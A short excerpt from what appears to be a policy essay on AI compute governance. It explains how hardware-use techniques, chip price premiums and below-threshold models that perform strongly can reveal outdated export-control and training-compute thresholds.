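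Speed can also rise without a change in the hardware. The LessWrong article gives the example of splitting prefill and decode between different chips, which Nvidia announced for its Rubin CPX platform in September 2025. This lets operators use much more of the arithmetic speed and bandwidth they already have. If a method like this doubles the output of typical data centres, a cluster limit set earlier will permit twice as much AI work as officials intended.

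Officials can use chip prices to detect problems with a threshold that don't show up in chip specifications. Buyers in China have paid well above the manufacturer's price for restricted chips, which suggests that permitted ones were not good substitutes. Officials would have reason to think they were restricting the wrong feature if that premium disappeared while demand for computing power stayed high, or if buyers began paying more for a permitted chip than for a restricted one with a higher TPP. They would first need to rule out a rise in smuggling, which would also lower the premium.

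One sign that a training-compute threshold is out of date is a model below it that performs as well as recent models above it. A single case may reflect an unusually skilled developer. If several developers do this within a few months, the threshold is probably out of date because methods have changed. Before deciding what to change, regulators should check whether the computation has shifted to a teacher model, a reward model or longer reasoning.
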